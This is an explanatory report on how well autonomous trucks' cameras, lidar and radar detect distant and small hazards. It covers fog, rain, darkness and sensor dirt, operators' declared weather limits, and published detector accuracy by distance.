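NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), part of an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, asks for the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies an object, and for the accuracy of its speed measurements. It requests each figure for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. For a truck, the list should also include the object's size and reflectivity, and how often the system detects it at the reported distance. A truck has to detect the object nearly every time, which a video of one successful detection can't show.

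### How well do the sensors cover each other's gaps?

The table compares the sensors at 250 metres, using the example figures above and a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high.

| Sensor | Spacing or resolution at 250 m | Stopped car | 30 cm tyre fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, full image | 6 cm | 30 pixels wide | 5 pixels wide |
| Camera, image shrunk threefold | 18 cm | 10 pixels wide | under 2 pixels wide |
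| Lidar, lines 0.3° apart | 1.3 m | about one line | one line in a quarter of scans |
| Lidar, lines 0.1° apart | 44 cm | three or four lines | one line or none |
| Radar, 1.1° | 4.9 m | merges with nearby stationary objects | weak echo, often lost among others |

The camera has enough pixels to recognise the car, the lidar measures how far away it is, even in the dark, and the radar confirms how fast the gap is closing. If dust blocks the cameras' view of the road, Aurora's software relies more on radar.

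Combining the sensors requires precise alignment. Ghilotti and colleagues checked the angles between the sensors on their truck to within 0.015°, about the width of one camera pixel, and synchronised the different types of sensor to within 5 milliseconds. A truck at 65 mph moves about 15 cm in that time. Larger errors could place the lidar's single line of points on the wrong object in the image.

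The tyre fragment is hard for all three sensors to detect. It is dark, so it stands out poorly in the camera image and returns little laser light. It is also small, so it can fall between the lidar's lines and gives the radar a weak echo. This matters when a developer argues that three sensors are very unlikely to fail together. Suppose each sensor misses 0.5% of hazards. If the misses are independent, all three sensors miss the same hazard once in 8 million. But if every miss comes from the same difficult 1% of hazards, and each sensor independently misses half of those, all three miss one hazard in 800, even though each sensor's average miss rate is still 0.5%. These figures are invented, but real hazards certainly vary in difficulty, so a developer can't simply multiply the average miss rates.

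Some hazards, such as a car hidden behind a hill, escape every sensor. Cameras and lidar both depend on light, so fog and dirt weaken both. Most developers also feed all the data into shared software, which may dismiss an unfamiliar object even if several sensors detected it. Weißenberg (2026) writes in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* that neither camera-only nor multi-sensor vehicles recognise unusual scenarios reliably.

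### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar a "crutch" and a "fool's errand". When sensors disagree, the software has to choose between them. According to 试驾备忘录, Musk considers that ambiguity more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor, and Tesla found that adding radar made the overall signal noisier. Other arguments for cameras are that people drive with their eyes and that cameras are cheap enough to put on millions of cars, whose recordings can then train the software.

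Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, thinks cameras alone can only "approximately match" a human driver, TechRadar reports in *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. He accepts that human drivers prove eyes can be enough, but Waymo also uses lidar and radar because it wants to drive better than humans do.

Musk is partly right about disagreement between sensors. A radar that reports every bridge as an obstacle makes driving worse if the software relies on it too much. But removing the radar only hides the uncertainty, because the system then has no second measurement to contradict the camera when it misses a stopped car in glare. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relaying another outlet's report, reports that Musk conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would beat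 cameras alone, and said that no radar was good enough at the time.

Tesla's crash record gives the critics some support. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. The system often failed to detect that its cameras were impaired until just before impact. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla says a newer method of reading the camera chips, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the effect of glare. In March, NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

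Nine crashes among roughly 2.4 million cars are not enough evidence to determine how much radar would have helped, especially without a comparison group. NHTSA also suspects that Tesla's records missed some crashes. The cars had driver-assistance systems and were not driverless.

Darkness is a clearer test. In October 2026, Tesla extended its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 to 11 pm, and Musk said the main obstacle to running later was avoiding pets, "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, points out that lidar doesn't need daylight or contrast to detect such objects.

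The case for lidar is stronger for a truck than for a city robotaxi, because a car doing 30 mph can stop well within the reach of its headlights, but a loaded truck at highway speed can't. Better camera chips may detect dark objects from farther away. Until a developer shows that they detect them far enough away for the truck to stop, a camera-only truck would have to drive more slowly at night.

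## How do rain, fog, dust, darkness and dirt shorten the view?

In fog that limits human sight to 200 metres, a lidar that reaches 450 metres in clear air reaches only about 100 metres. To stop within that distance on a wet road, a loaded truck would have to slow to about 42 mph. Rain weakens light much less than fog does, but it causes false returns and leaves water on the sensors. Darkness affects only the cameras.

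### Fog and dust

Fog droplets scatter light out of a beam and absorb a little of it. Each metre of fog removes the same share of whatever light is left, so the beam weakens exponentially:

P(R) = P₀·e^(−αR)

P₀ is the starting power, R is the distance, and α is the attenuation coefficient, which is larger in thicker fog. Meteorologists define visibility, V, as the distance at which 5% of the light remains, so α is about 3/V.

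A lidar's light crosses the fog twice, which multiplies the return by e^(−2αR). The return also falls with the square of distance, as it does in clear air. If R₀ is the greatest distance at which the lidar can detect an object in clear air, its range in fog is the R that satisfies

R·e^(αR) = R₀

When visibility is 200 metres, α is 0.015 per metre. At a range of 100 metres, e^(αR) is then about 4.5, and multiplying this by the range gives 450 metres. A lidar with a clear-air range of 450 metres therefore reaches about 100 metres in this fog. The table gives the same calculation for other visibilities, and for a lidar with a clear-air range of one kilometre, which Aurora claims for its newest sensor.

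| Visibility | Range of a 450 m lidar | Range of a 1,000 m lidar |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 227 m | 350 m |
| 500 m | 166 m | 239 m |
| 200 m | 100 m | 134 m |
| 100 m | 65 m | 83 m |
| 50 m | 40 m | 50 m |

The better lidar is about five times as sensitive as the other, but in fog with 200-metre visibility its range is only 34 metres longer. A more powerful sensor helps little in thick fog because the light needed increases exponentially with distance.

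Even these ranges are optimistic, because the formula leaves out the light that fog scatters back into the sensor, much as it scatters headlights back at a driver. In *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2018) tested four lidars in a fog chamber. The fog produced returns that cluttered the data, and changing the sensors' internal settings recovered only some of the lost performance. Fog chambers are typically a few tens of metres long, so they can show how a lidar fails in dense fog but can't test it at the distances a truck needs.

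Cameras lose contrast at the same exponential rate. The light they detect crosses the fog only once, but the fog also adds a grey glow. In practice, a camera's range is close to the visibility a person would report.

Unlike light, radar passes through fog almost undisturbed, because fog droplets are around a hundredth of a millimetre across, hundreds of times smaller than the 3.9-millimetre waves of automotive radar. In fog with 200 metres of visibility, light loses 78% of its power every 100 metres, while radar loses well under 1%. But radar has trouble separating a stopped car from the guardrail beside it, so a truck can't necessarily carry on at full speed using radar alone.

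Dust weakens light in much the same way, and it can arrive suddenly. Aurora had to validate its trucks' behaviour in dust storms before it opened the Fort Worth to El Paso route. Its letter to shareholders that autumn showed its combined sensors penetrating dense dust at twice the range of its cameras. Aurora didn't give either range in the letter, and twice a very short range may still be too short for highway speed.

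### Rain, snow and spray

Heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour removes about a fifth of a light beam's power every 100 metres. By the same formula, it cuts the range of a 450-metre lidar to about 260 metres. A truck doing 65 mph on a wet road can stop within 212 metres, even with the cautious braking figure used earlier, so the light lost in the air would not by itself force the truck to slow down.

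Radar has less of an advantage in rain than people often assume, because heavy rain weakens radar waves about as much per metre as it weakens light. Raindrops have this effect because they are a millimetre or more across, close to the radar's wavelength. Radar still works better overall, partly because its echo already weakens so steeply with distance that a given loss of power shortens its range less. It also tolerates dirt and doesn't usually register single drops as objects.

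Lidar registers raindrops and snowflakes as false points. A return weakens with the square of distance, so a raindrop 5 metres away needs to send back only 1/2,500 as much light as a car 250 metres away to look equally bright. Snowflakes are larger and fall more slowly, so they produce more false points. Many lidars record several returns from each pulse, which lets the software discard a drop and keep the solid object behind it. Software can also delete points that have no neighbours, since drops and flakes are scattered while a car's points are close together. At long range, though, a real object such as a tyre 200 metres away may produce only one or two points, so a filter that removes snow could remove it too.

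FMCW lidar's speed measurements are of limited help in distinguishing raindrops from stationary obstacles. A raindrop falls straight down, so a forward-facing lidar measures both as approaching at the truck's speed.

Spray is harder to filter than rain. On a wet highway, a truck's tyres throw up a cloud of droplets that trails behind it and can drift into the next lane. The cloud is dense enough to return a solid-looking cluster of points, and it moves with the traffic. Detection software can mistake it for a vehicle, causing needless braking, or miss a real car inside it. Weather forecasts don't help much, because spray depends on the traffic and the water on the road and can persist after the rain has stopped.

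*BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compares several detectors in dry weather and rain, using nuScenes, a public collection of city driving in Boston and Singapore. It scores them by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100% and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many false detections it makes. A lidar-only detector scored 62.9% in dry weather and 59.2% in rain. A camera-only detector scored much lower but hardly changed, at 32.9% and 33.7%. A system combining both sensors scored 68.2% and 69.9%, so the cameras made up for what the lidar lost. This is encouraging for multi-sensor trucks, but the test covered objects within about 50 metres on city streets, with little of the spray found on highways.

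In 2021 the American Automobile Association tested driver-assistance systems by spraying the windscreens of four cars to imitate moderate to heavy rain and driving them towards a stopped vehicle. The cars hit it in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% of runs at 35 mph. Only the windscreens were sprayed, so poor grip probably wasn't the cause. These were ordinary cars that relied heavily on a camera behind the windscreen, and a driverless truck should do better. But the collision rate nearly doubled when speed rose by 10 mph, which is a concern for trucks that travel at 65 mph.

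There is little public data on bad weather at the distances trucks need to see. Ghilotti and colleagues' survey of driving datasets lists SeeingThroughFog, a difficult-weather dataset of 13,500 labelled samples. Its labels extend to 120 metres, less than a loaded truck needs to stop from 65 mph on a dry road. Ghilotti and colleagues' own truck dataset extends to 400 metres, with about 10% recorded in fog and another 10% in rain or snow.

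### Darkness

Lidar and radar work as well at night as by day, and lidar may work slightly better because there is no sunlight to interfere. On an unlit highway, a truck's cameras can detect little except lamps and reflectors beyond the reach of its dipped headlights.

In the *BEVFusion* tests, the camera-only detector's mAP fell from 33.7% by day to 13.5% at night. The lidar-only detector's fell from 62.8% to 35.4%, although lidar doesn't need daylight. Part of both drops probably comes from the test data rather than the dark, because night scenes in nuScenes contain few or no examples of some types of object, and mAP gives every type equal weight.

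Crash records give clearer evidence that ordinary car systems work poorly in the dark. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Cars with it had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but there was no difference on unlit roads at night. In 2025 the institute reported tests in which three cars approached a dummy in the dark at 25 mph. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit it in 84% and 88% of runs, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Reflective strips like those on roadworkers' clothing made the Honda and the Mazda perform worse, perhaps because they broke up the human outline that the software had been trained to recognise. A truck with lidar has another way to detect a roadworker, provided its software doesn't require the camera to detect them too.

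Thermal cameras could fill part of the gap. They record the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres, so a pedestrian or a deer stands out against a cool road without lighting. Their resolution is low. A sensor 640 pixels wide with a 30° view covers about 16 cm per pixel at 200 metres, which puts three pixels across a person and about 11 from head to foot. That may be enough to notice someone, but it gives little detail for telling a person from an animal. People are also harder to detect when the road is as warm as a human body, as it often is on a Texas summer evening, and a tyre fragment that has cooled to the temperature of the asphalt may not show up. Ordinary glass blocks these wavelengths, so the camera needs a special window outside the cab, which also needs cleaning.

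Night scenes are under-represented in training data. In Ghilotti and colleagues' dataset, 367 of the 3,828 sequences (just under 10%) were recorded at night. Driverless trucks that run around the clock spend a far larger share of their time in the dark.

### Dirt on the sensors

Dirt can blind a single sensor on one truck, unlike fog, which affects every truck on the road equally. Insects leave opaque spots, mud can cover a sensor's whole window, and road salt dries into a film that scatters light. Ice blocks some of the light and bends the rest.

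A film on a lidar's window weakens the signal twice, because the light passes through it going out and coming back. If the film lets through 70% of the light each time, the lidar receives 49% of its normal return. Range grows with the square root of power, so it falls to 70% of normal, from 450 metres to 315, for example. An insect on the window of a scanning lidar may instead block the beam in just one direction, leaving a small blind spot while the rest of the scene looks normal.

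Water on the sensor window is a particular problem for lidars that work at 1,550 nanometres, such as Aurora's, because it absorbs light at that wavelength. A drop one millimetre thick lets through only about a third of the light in each direction. The same drop would absorb almost no light at 905 nanometres, though it would still bend the beam.

On Aurora's trucks, nozzles at each sensor fire high-pressure air and washer fluid across its surface. The fluid loosens dirt, and the air strips off the fluid and any rainwater. According to Aurora, this cleans each lens in a fraction of a second. Aurora's *Delivering a commercial service year-round* shows the system working in heavy rain, and in its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora promised better cleaning on the new generation of hardware. Aurora gives no figures for how much range cleaning restores to a dirty sensor, or how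 quickly dried insects come off.

A truck can't wash its sensors continuously. Bot Auto's *First Responder Interaction Plan* lists eight lidars and 15 cameras on each truck. If each of the 23 used 10 millilitres of fluid a minute, a nine-hour trip would take about 124 litres. It makes sense to blow water off with air and save the fluid for dirt. The truck also needs to clean overlapping sensors at different times, since at 65 mph it travels 9 metres during a 0.3-second blast. In freezing weather the fluid needs antifreeze, and the sensor windows may need heaters, because cold air alone won't remove ice.

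### What speed fits a shortened view?

A truck that can see a distance D ahead should travel no faster than the speed from which it can stop within D. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at

The table uses the same delay (t) and decelerations (a) as the earlier stopping distances.

| Visible distance | Dry road | Wet road | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 33 mph | 28 mph | 19 mph |
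| 100 m | 51 mph | 42 mph | 28 mph |
| 150 m | 65 mph | 53 mph | 36 mph |
| 200 m | 77 mph | 63 mph | 42 mph |

These speeds are upper limits for a stationary obstacle on a level road. A wrong-way driver or a downhill slope would require a lower speed.

Slowing down isn't always the safe choice, either. In 100-metre fog, the 450-metre lidar reaches 65 metres, so the truck should go no faster than about 33 mph on a wet road. Many human drivers will be going much faster, and one may hit the truck from behind. Leaving the highway may then be safer than driving slowly on it.

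A truck also needs time to slow down before a dust storm reaches it. If a wall of dust is approaching at 35 mph and visibility inside it is 50 metres, a truck doing 65 mph has to slow to 33 mph before they meet. With the usual 1.5-second delay before braking and gentle braking at 1.5 m/s², the truck and the storm together cover about 425 metres while the truck slows. The truck must therefore recognise the dust almost as soon as it comes within 450 metres, or brake harder with traffic behind it.

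### Can a truck tell how far it can see?

All of this depends on the truck estimating D accurately. Aurora says its perception system constantly assesses the range and quality of the signal from its sensors, and Curry (2023) described an early version of the software that slowed the truck in rain, snow and fog. Neither account gives the accuracy of the range estimate.

A sensor gets no return when the road is empty or when it fails to detect an obstacle, so the system cannot tell the two apart. It needs to test its view on something it knows is there. It can check whether it detects a mapped sign or barrier at the expected distance, or how far ahead it still receives returns from the road surface. The light scattered back from nearby fog also gives an estimate of α. But a desert highway may have few landmarks, and measuring the fog around the truck gives little information about a thicker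 bank 200 metres further on.

Landmarks can also give a misleading estimate of how far a truck can see, because they are often made to be visible. Suppose a lidar can detect a surface that reflects 10% of light from 450 metres away in clear air, and a road sign sends back a thousand times as much light as that surface. In fog that limits visibility to 200 metres, the lidar would detect the sign from about 265 metres away, but a tyre that reflects 5% of light from only 87 metres. On a wet road, a truck that set its speed by the sign would keep going at 65 mph, although it would need to slow to about 39 mph to be able to stop for the tyre. A safe estimate has to be based on the darkest object that the truck must avoid, and engineers can check it only by putting such objects in real fog and measuring how far away the system detects them.

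In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA investigated, the system often detected too late that its cameras were impaired. A truck with several kinds of sensor can more easily recognize poor visibility, because radar may detect a vehicle that the cameras and lidar have missed, and that disagreement suggests that visibility is poor. The truck gets no such warning when all its sensors miss the same obstacle.

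### The weather limits operators declare

Developers used to mostly avoid bad weather. In 2023, according to Curry, Aurora planned its hauls with customers for clear conditions, though its trucks still had to cope with sudden storms. When driverless service began in 2025, Aurora did not yet run driverless in rain, and it limited the trucks to sustained winds of 25 mph and gusts of 35 mph. Wind limits are mainly for keeping a tall trailer in its lane, though wind can also shorten the view by raising dust.

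Aurora told shareholders in February 2026 that weather of all kinds had constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time during 2025. It rains less often than that in Texas, but the figure is more plausible if it includes wind and forecasts, since bad weather anywhere along a route of several hundred miles can hold up the whole trip.

Aurora extended driverless operation to dust first, with the El Paso route in October 2025. Support for rain and heavy wind was delayed to a software release in January 2026, a couple of weeks later than Aurora had expected, Trucking Dive reported. By February, Aurora had validated driverless operation in rain, fog and heavy wind and had opened the route between El Paso and Phoenix in both directions. In May it said the next release would cover more severe rain.

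These announcements widened the limits without putting numbers on them. The 2025 report gave wind speeds, but the February letter doesn't define "heavy wind" or give limits for rain or visibility. Aurora also didn't publish a visibility limit for dust when it opened the El Paso route. In dust, the truck slows down, and it pulls over or leaves the highway if its perception degrades significantly. A limit based on what the sensors can detect at the time makes more sense than a fixed one, because dust varies so much from one minute to the next. But safety then depends on the truck's own estimate of how far it can see, and outsiders have no number to check.

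Other developers are no more precise. Bot Auto says its trucks are prepared for light rain, snow and fog but may stop somewhere safe in extreme weather. It doesn't define "light" or "extreme". In Waabi's plan for supervised trucks, the person in the cab takes over if extreme weather arrives suddenly, which won't be possible once the cab is empty.

Winter weather remains the largest gap. Aurora's 2025 report ruled out icy roads, and neither of its letters from the first half of 2026 adds ice or snow. Its president, Ossa Fisher, had told Trucking Dive that ice and snow would come later than fog and rain. Robotaxis are somewhat further along, but they mostly drive at city speeds, where a much shorter view is enough. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says its cars already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, while snow is still in development.

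Lu and colleagues also name winter operation as a persistent weakness of autonomous trucks. They attribute fewer than 10% of the 53 serious truck crashes in their sample to weather or the environment, but weather played a part in more than that, because they count drivers who lost control on wet or icy roads under human error. A fleet that stays in the southern states and parks when the roads freeze avoids many of those conditions, so its safety record is weak evidence of how the same trucks would cope with a northern winter.

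## How well does perception software find distant and small objects?

In the main public test at the distances that matter for trucks, the best detector for camera images has a mean average precision (mAP) of 63.9% on objects within 50 metres and 15.3% on objects beyond 250 metres. Most systems that must also locate each object in three dimensions score lower at every distance. mAP is not the share of hazards a truck would detect, and these scores come from public research models, not the software on driverless trucks.

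### How a detector learns

A detector is a neural network, a long series of calculations that depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, people draw a box around each object in thousands of recorded frames and label its type. The network processes a frame and produces its own boxes, each with a type and a confidence score. A formula called the loss measures how far those boxes are from the human ones, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. After many repetitions, the network also detects objects in new frames, provided they resemble the ones it trained on.

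Rare objects add little to the training loss, so the network learns little about them. For example, Palladin and colleagues trained on frames containing 194,807 labelled cars but only 2,448 people and 157 bikes. Distant objects have a similar disadvantage. *Telescope* (Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the images of TruckDrive, the dataset from Torc and Princeton, objects beyond 250 metres are about as common as nearby ones but fill a negligible share of the pixels.

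Training also penalises the network for detecting things that nobody labelled. If a training frame shows a mattress in the road and the annotators had no category for it, the network learns to treat it as background.

### What mAP measures and leaves out

mAP is built from two simpler measures. Recall (R) is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision (P) is the share of its detections that are real:

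R = TP/(TP + FN)  and  P = TP/(TP + FP)

TP is the number of correct detections, FN the number of missed objects and FP the number of false alarms. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that this trade-off traces:

AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

mAP is the mean of AP over all object types. Suppose a scene has ten cars. At a high threshold the detector finds five of them with no false alarms. At a low one it finds eight, with eight false alarms, and it never finds the other two. Its AP is roughly 0.5 × 100% + 0.3 × 50%, or 65%.

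A detection counts as correct only if its box matches the real one closely enough. In 2D tests, the area the two boxes share must usually be at least 50% of the total area they cover. If a distant car is 10 pixels wide and 8 high, a box that is two pixels off in both directions matches by only 43%, so it counts as both a miss and a false alarm. At a tenth of the distance, the car is 100 pixels by 80, and the same error leaves a match of 91%. Part of the fall in mAP with distance therefore comes from the scoring, even though a truck could still brake properly for an object whose box is slightly out of place.

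The camera-radar detector in *EviScope* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had an mAP of 8.6% at 100 to 150 metres, yet it put a box within 2 metres of about three-quarters of the objects there. That recall figure includes even the lowest-confidence boxes, so it overstates how many objects a truck could act on.

mAP also treats every miss of a given type alike, whether the car is in the truck's lane or beyond the central barrier. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give an example from a set of simulated crashes in which the detector missed one vehicle in every frame until the collision. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector found nearly everything else.

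### Results by distance

The research truck that collected the TruckDrive data carried 37 sensors, including ten lidars, ten radars and at least 11 cameras, through eight US states over two years. Ghilotti and colleagues provide labels for 165,000 frames, with 3D boxes out to 400 metres and 2D boxes out to a kilometre. They trained publicly available detectors on about 140,000 of these frames and tested them on the other 25,000. The detectors were designed for shorter distances, but this training included highway scenes at long range.

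| Detector | Sensors | Boxes | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Beyond 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Camera | 2D | 63.9% | 54.6% | 43.2% | 15.3% |
| YOLO11x | Camera | 2D | 36.3% | 29.4% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| Far3D | Camera | 3D | 35.5% | 11.1% | 0.33% | – |
| TransFusion-L | Lidar | 3D | 30.1% | 22.3% | 22.3% | – |
| BEVFusion | Lidar and camera | 3D | 32.3% | 22.8% | 22.7% | – |

Cameras can pick up cars at 200 metres, where the 2D detector DINO scores 43.2%. Far3D, a 3D detector, scores 0.33% at the same distance. A 2D detector only has to find the car in the image, while a 3D detector must also estimate its distance. Camera-based distance estimates in this range were wrong by 20 metres or more on average, and a box 20 metres from the real car counts as wrong.

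Lidar solves most of that problem, and the lidar-based scores barely change between the two farther bands. Adding cameras to lidar raises the score at 150 to 250 metres by only 0.4 points, which may be no more than random variation. When Lyu and colleagues trained one detector seven times with different random starting points, its mAP had a standard deviation of 0.45 points.

The best 2D result beyond 250 metres has since doubled. Ewen and colleagues' detector, Telescope, first uses a small copy of the image to estimate where the distant objects are. It then warps the full image to magnify that region and shrink the foreground. Telescope scores 32.6% beyond 250 metres, against 18.5% for the best rival they tested. Most of the improvement came from a better training method and an image encoder trained on far more pictures, as the same network scored 29.2% without the warping. The warping added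 3.4 points at long range but lowered the score within 50 metres by 8.4 points.

Telescope's lead at shorter distances is less certain. In Ewen and colleagues' tests, DINO scored 18.9% at 150 to 250 metres, less than half of what Ghilotti and colleagues had reported for it on the same dataset. Telescope's 33.5% in that band is also below that earlier figure. Ewen and colleagues also estimated each object's distance from the height of its box and the average height for its type. If the average SUV is 1.5 metres tall, a 1.8-metre SUV 300 metres away would be recorded as 250 metres away.

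### Why large overhead grids lose small objects

Many 3D detectors, including BEVFusion, convert the sensor data into a bird's-eye-view grid, a flat map of the surroundings seen from above. Each cell holds a list of numbers that summarises what the sensors measured there. If the grid reaches a distance R in every direction and each cell is c metres wide, the number of cells is

N = (2R/c)²

A grid of half-metre cells needs 40,000 cells to cover a range of 50 metres and a million to cover 250 metres. Five times the range therefore needs 25 times the memory, and the network has to process all those cells several times a second.

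A developer can save memory by making the cells larger. Ghilotti and colleagues did this to fit UniAD, a public system that plans a path directly from sensor data, into memory. They divided an area 250 metres across into 200 cells in each direction, each 1.25 metres wide. A car spans several of these cells, but a 30 cm tyre fragment covers about 6% of one, and the network merges the fragment's one or two laser points with those from the road around it. Later stages then blend each cell with its neighbours. The fragment's data ends up only slightly different from that of ordinary road, and no later stage can separate the two. UniAD's planned positions were off by 2 metres on average, more than half the width of a lane.

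Coarse cells harm detection as much near the truck as far away, because the cells are the same size everywhere. That may be why BEVFusion scores only 32.3% within 50 metres on TruckDrive, compared with 68.2% in dry weather on nuScenes, whose test covers about the same distance. The two datasets have different scenes and object types, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Far3D doesn't rely on such a grid. Its problems are the distance estimates and the shrunken images.

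### Storing only occupied space

Most of a large grid is empty, which suggests storing only the parts that contain something. Palladin and colleagues do this in a system called LRS4Fusion, which divides space into small boxes (voxels) and keeps only the occupied ones:

1. The system estimates a distance for every camera pixel, using the lidar points as a guide, and places the pixel's features in the matching voxel.
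2. It sorts the lidar points into voxels of the same kind and joins the two sets. Where only one sensor has data, it fills the other's place with zeros.
3. It takes the voxels from a moment earlier and shifts them to allow for the truck's own movement and for the speeds that the FMCW lidar measured.
4. Each voxel occupied now draws information from the earlier voxels around it.

The last step limits memory use, because old voxels never add to the current total. But if an object produces no occupied voxel at this moment, the system has nowhere to attach what it measured a second ago.

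Before training on human labels, LRS4Fusion also trains on unlabelled recordings. It learns to predict which points in space are solid, now and a few seconds ahead. Its predictions are checked against lidar data, in which a point that reflected the beam is solid and the space the beam crossed to reach it is empty.

On a test reaching 250 metres, LRS4Fusion scored 52.6% mAP, compared with 41.6% for the best earlier method, a relative gain of 26.6%. About eight of the 11 points came from the new design and three from training on unlabelled data. The test used an earlier Torc dataset with fewer object types, so the 52.6% can't be compared with the TruckDrive scores. BEVFusion, for example, scored 40.1% on that dataset and 26.5% on TruckDrive. The overall score also doesn't show how much of the gain was at 200 metres and how much at 40.

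Sparse methods can lose accuracy too. *QSRadar* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced a radar grid with a search for radar points near each suspected object. This halved memory use and nearly doubled the speed, and overall mAP rose by a point. At 100 to 150 metres, however, the grid version scored higher, 30.9% against 28.2%, mainly because it detected trailers better.

### How much do these results say about trucks in service?

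TruckDrive, LRS4Fusion and Telescope all come from Princeton and Torc, a truck developer with a commercial stake in the results. Felix Heide, a co-author of all three papers, is Torc's head of AI.

Researchers without that stake have found a similar decline. Yan and colleagues, who work at Chinese universities and research institutes, used MAN TruckScenes. This public dataset has 747 scenes from a heavy truck and a test range of 150 metres, according to *Horizon3D* (2026). Their camera-only detector's AP for cars was 74.6% within 25 metres and 0.2% at 100 to 150 metres. Adding radar raised these scores to 88.5% and 58.9%. *A2RL Vmax* (2026) gives a best mAP of about 40% on Argoverse 2, another dataset with a longer range than most, which is considerably lower than detectors achieve on datasets that stop at 80 metres.

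More importantly, public models may not resemble the ones operators use. An operator can collect far more data on its own routes, design its network around its own sensors and compare what they detect with a detailed map. None of the 3D detectors that Ghilotti and colleagues tested used the truck's ten radars. Operators' systems are probably much better, and would need to be, because a truck that detected stopped cars as poorly as Far3D could hardly complete the Dallas–Houston run. But no truck operator appears to publish recall or mAP by distance, so outsiders can't tell how much better these systems are.

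### Missed hazards and false braking

Ewen and colleagues compared two detectors, RFLA and RVSA, with almost the same mAP beyond 250 metres (18.5% and 18.3%). RFLA tended to report too many objects and RVSA too few, a difference that mAP doesn't show. On a truck, RFLA would cause needless braking, while RVSA would miss more hazards.

False alarms are a serious problem because the software checks the road often and real obstacles are rare. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and reports a non-existent obstacle in the truck's lane once in 10,000 frames. At 65 mph, that is one false alarm every 18 miles. If a real obstacle appears every 1,000 miles, the truck gets about 55 false alarms for each real obstacle.

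How sure should the system be before it brakes? If C_m is the cost of hitting a real obstacle and C_f the cost of braking hard for nothing, braking is worthwhile when the probability that the obstacle is real exceeds

p = C_f/(C_f + C_m)

If a collision is 100 times as bad as a false stop, the truck should brake hard whenever an alarm has more than about a 1% chance of being real. In the example, the chance is 1.8%, so the truck should brake hard at every alarm, or once every 18 miles, and no operator could run a freight service that way. The developer must either make false alarms far rarer or have the truck respond mildly at first, for instance by slowing gently while it takes more measurements.

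The formula also assumes that the confidence score is a true probability. But a network's scores are least reliable for objects unlike its training data, and the decision often matters most for those objects.

### Why repeated looks help less than they seem to

A truck gets many chances to detect the same object. Between 250 metres and 149 metres, the distance it needs to stop from 65 mph on a dry road, a lidar scanning ten times a second completes 34 scans. If the detector missed the object in half of them at random, the chance of missing it in all 34 would be

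0.5³⁴ ≈ 1 in 17 billion

One detection is rarely enough, though. If the system waits for three detections in a row, it has a 6.6% chance of never getting them in 34 scans, even when the misses are random. Developers can use looser rules, such as three detections in any five scans, but these let through more false alarms.

In practice, successive scans tend to miss the same objects, just as different sensors do. The network applies the same weights to nearly the same image each time, so if it mistakes an overturned trailer for a bridge in one scan, it will probably do so in the next. Suppose 99% of objects are ordinary and the detector misses them in just under half of scans, and it misses the unusual 1% in 99% of scans. Its average miss rate is still 50%. But the chance of missing an unusual object in 34 consecutive scans is 0.99³⁴, or 71%, so the truck fails to detect about one object in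 140. These numbers are invented, but they show that the average miss rate per scan is almost no guide to how many objects the system never detects.

Lyu and colleagues' detector found 71% of the objects that returned no radar echo and 90% of those that returned more than 15. At 100 to 150 metres, the farthest band, 73% of cars returned no echo, compared with 23% of trucks. An object that reflects radar poorly in one scan is likely to do so in the next. But the link between echoes and detection is weaker in that band, where the detector found 72% of objects with no echo and 71% of those with six to 15.

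Evidence is mixed on whether feeding past frames into the network improves detection. Lyu and colleagues' detector improved from 22.4% to 25.9% mAP when it used eight frames instead of two. Before it was trained on unlabelled recordings, LRS4Fusion scored 50.8% with no past frames, 49.6% with one second of them and 51.2% with three seconds. Palladin and colleagues suggest that objects move so far between frames at highway speed that the system has difficulty lining them up.

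As the truck gets closer to an object, the object fills more of the image and returns more laser points, which helps end a run of missed detections. A car at 149 metres appears 1.7 times as wide in the image as it does at 250 metres. But if the system first recognises a hazard at 100 metres, the truck can no longer stop before reaching it.

### Detecting objects without recognising them

According to *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), which cites the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year in the United States from 2011 to 2014. Detectors perform poorly on debris. On TruckDrive, Grounding DINO, a model that links images to words, scored 59.1% on cars but 2.4% on debris. Telescope scored 39.7% on debris with its warping and 45.1% without it. These scores combine all distances, so they don't show whether either version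 would detect a tyre at 200 metres.

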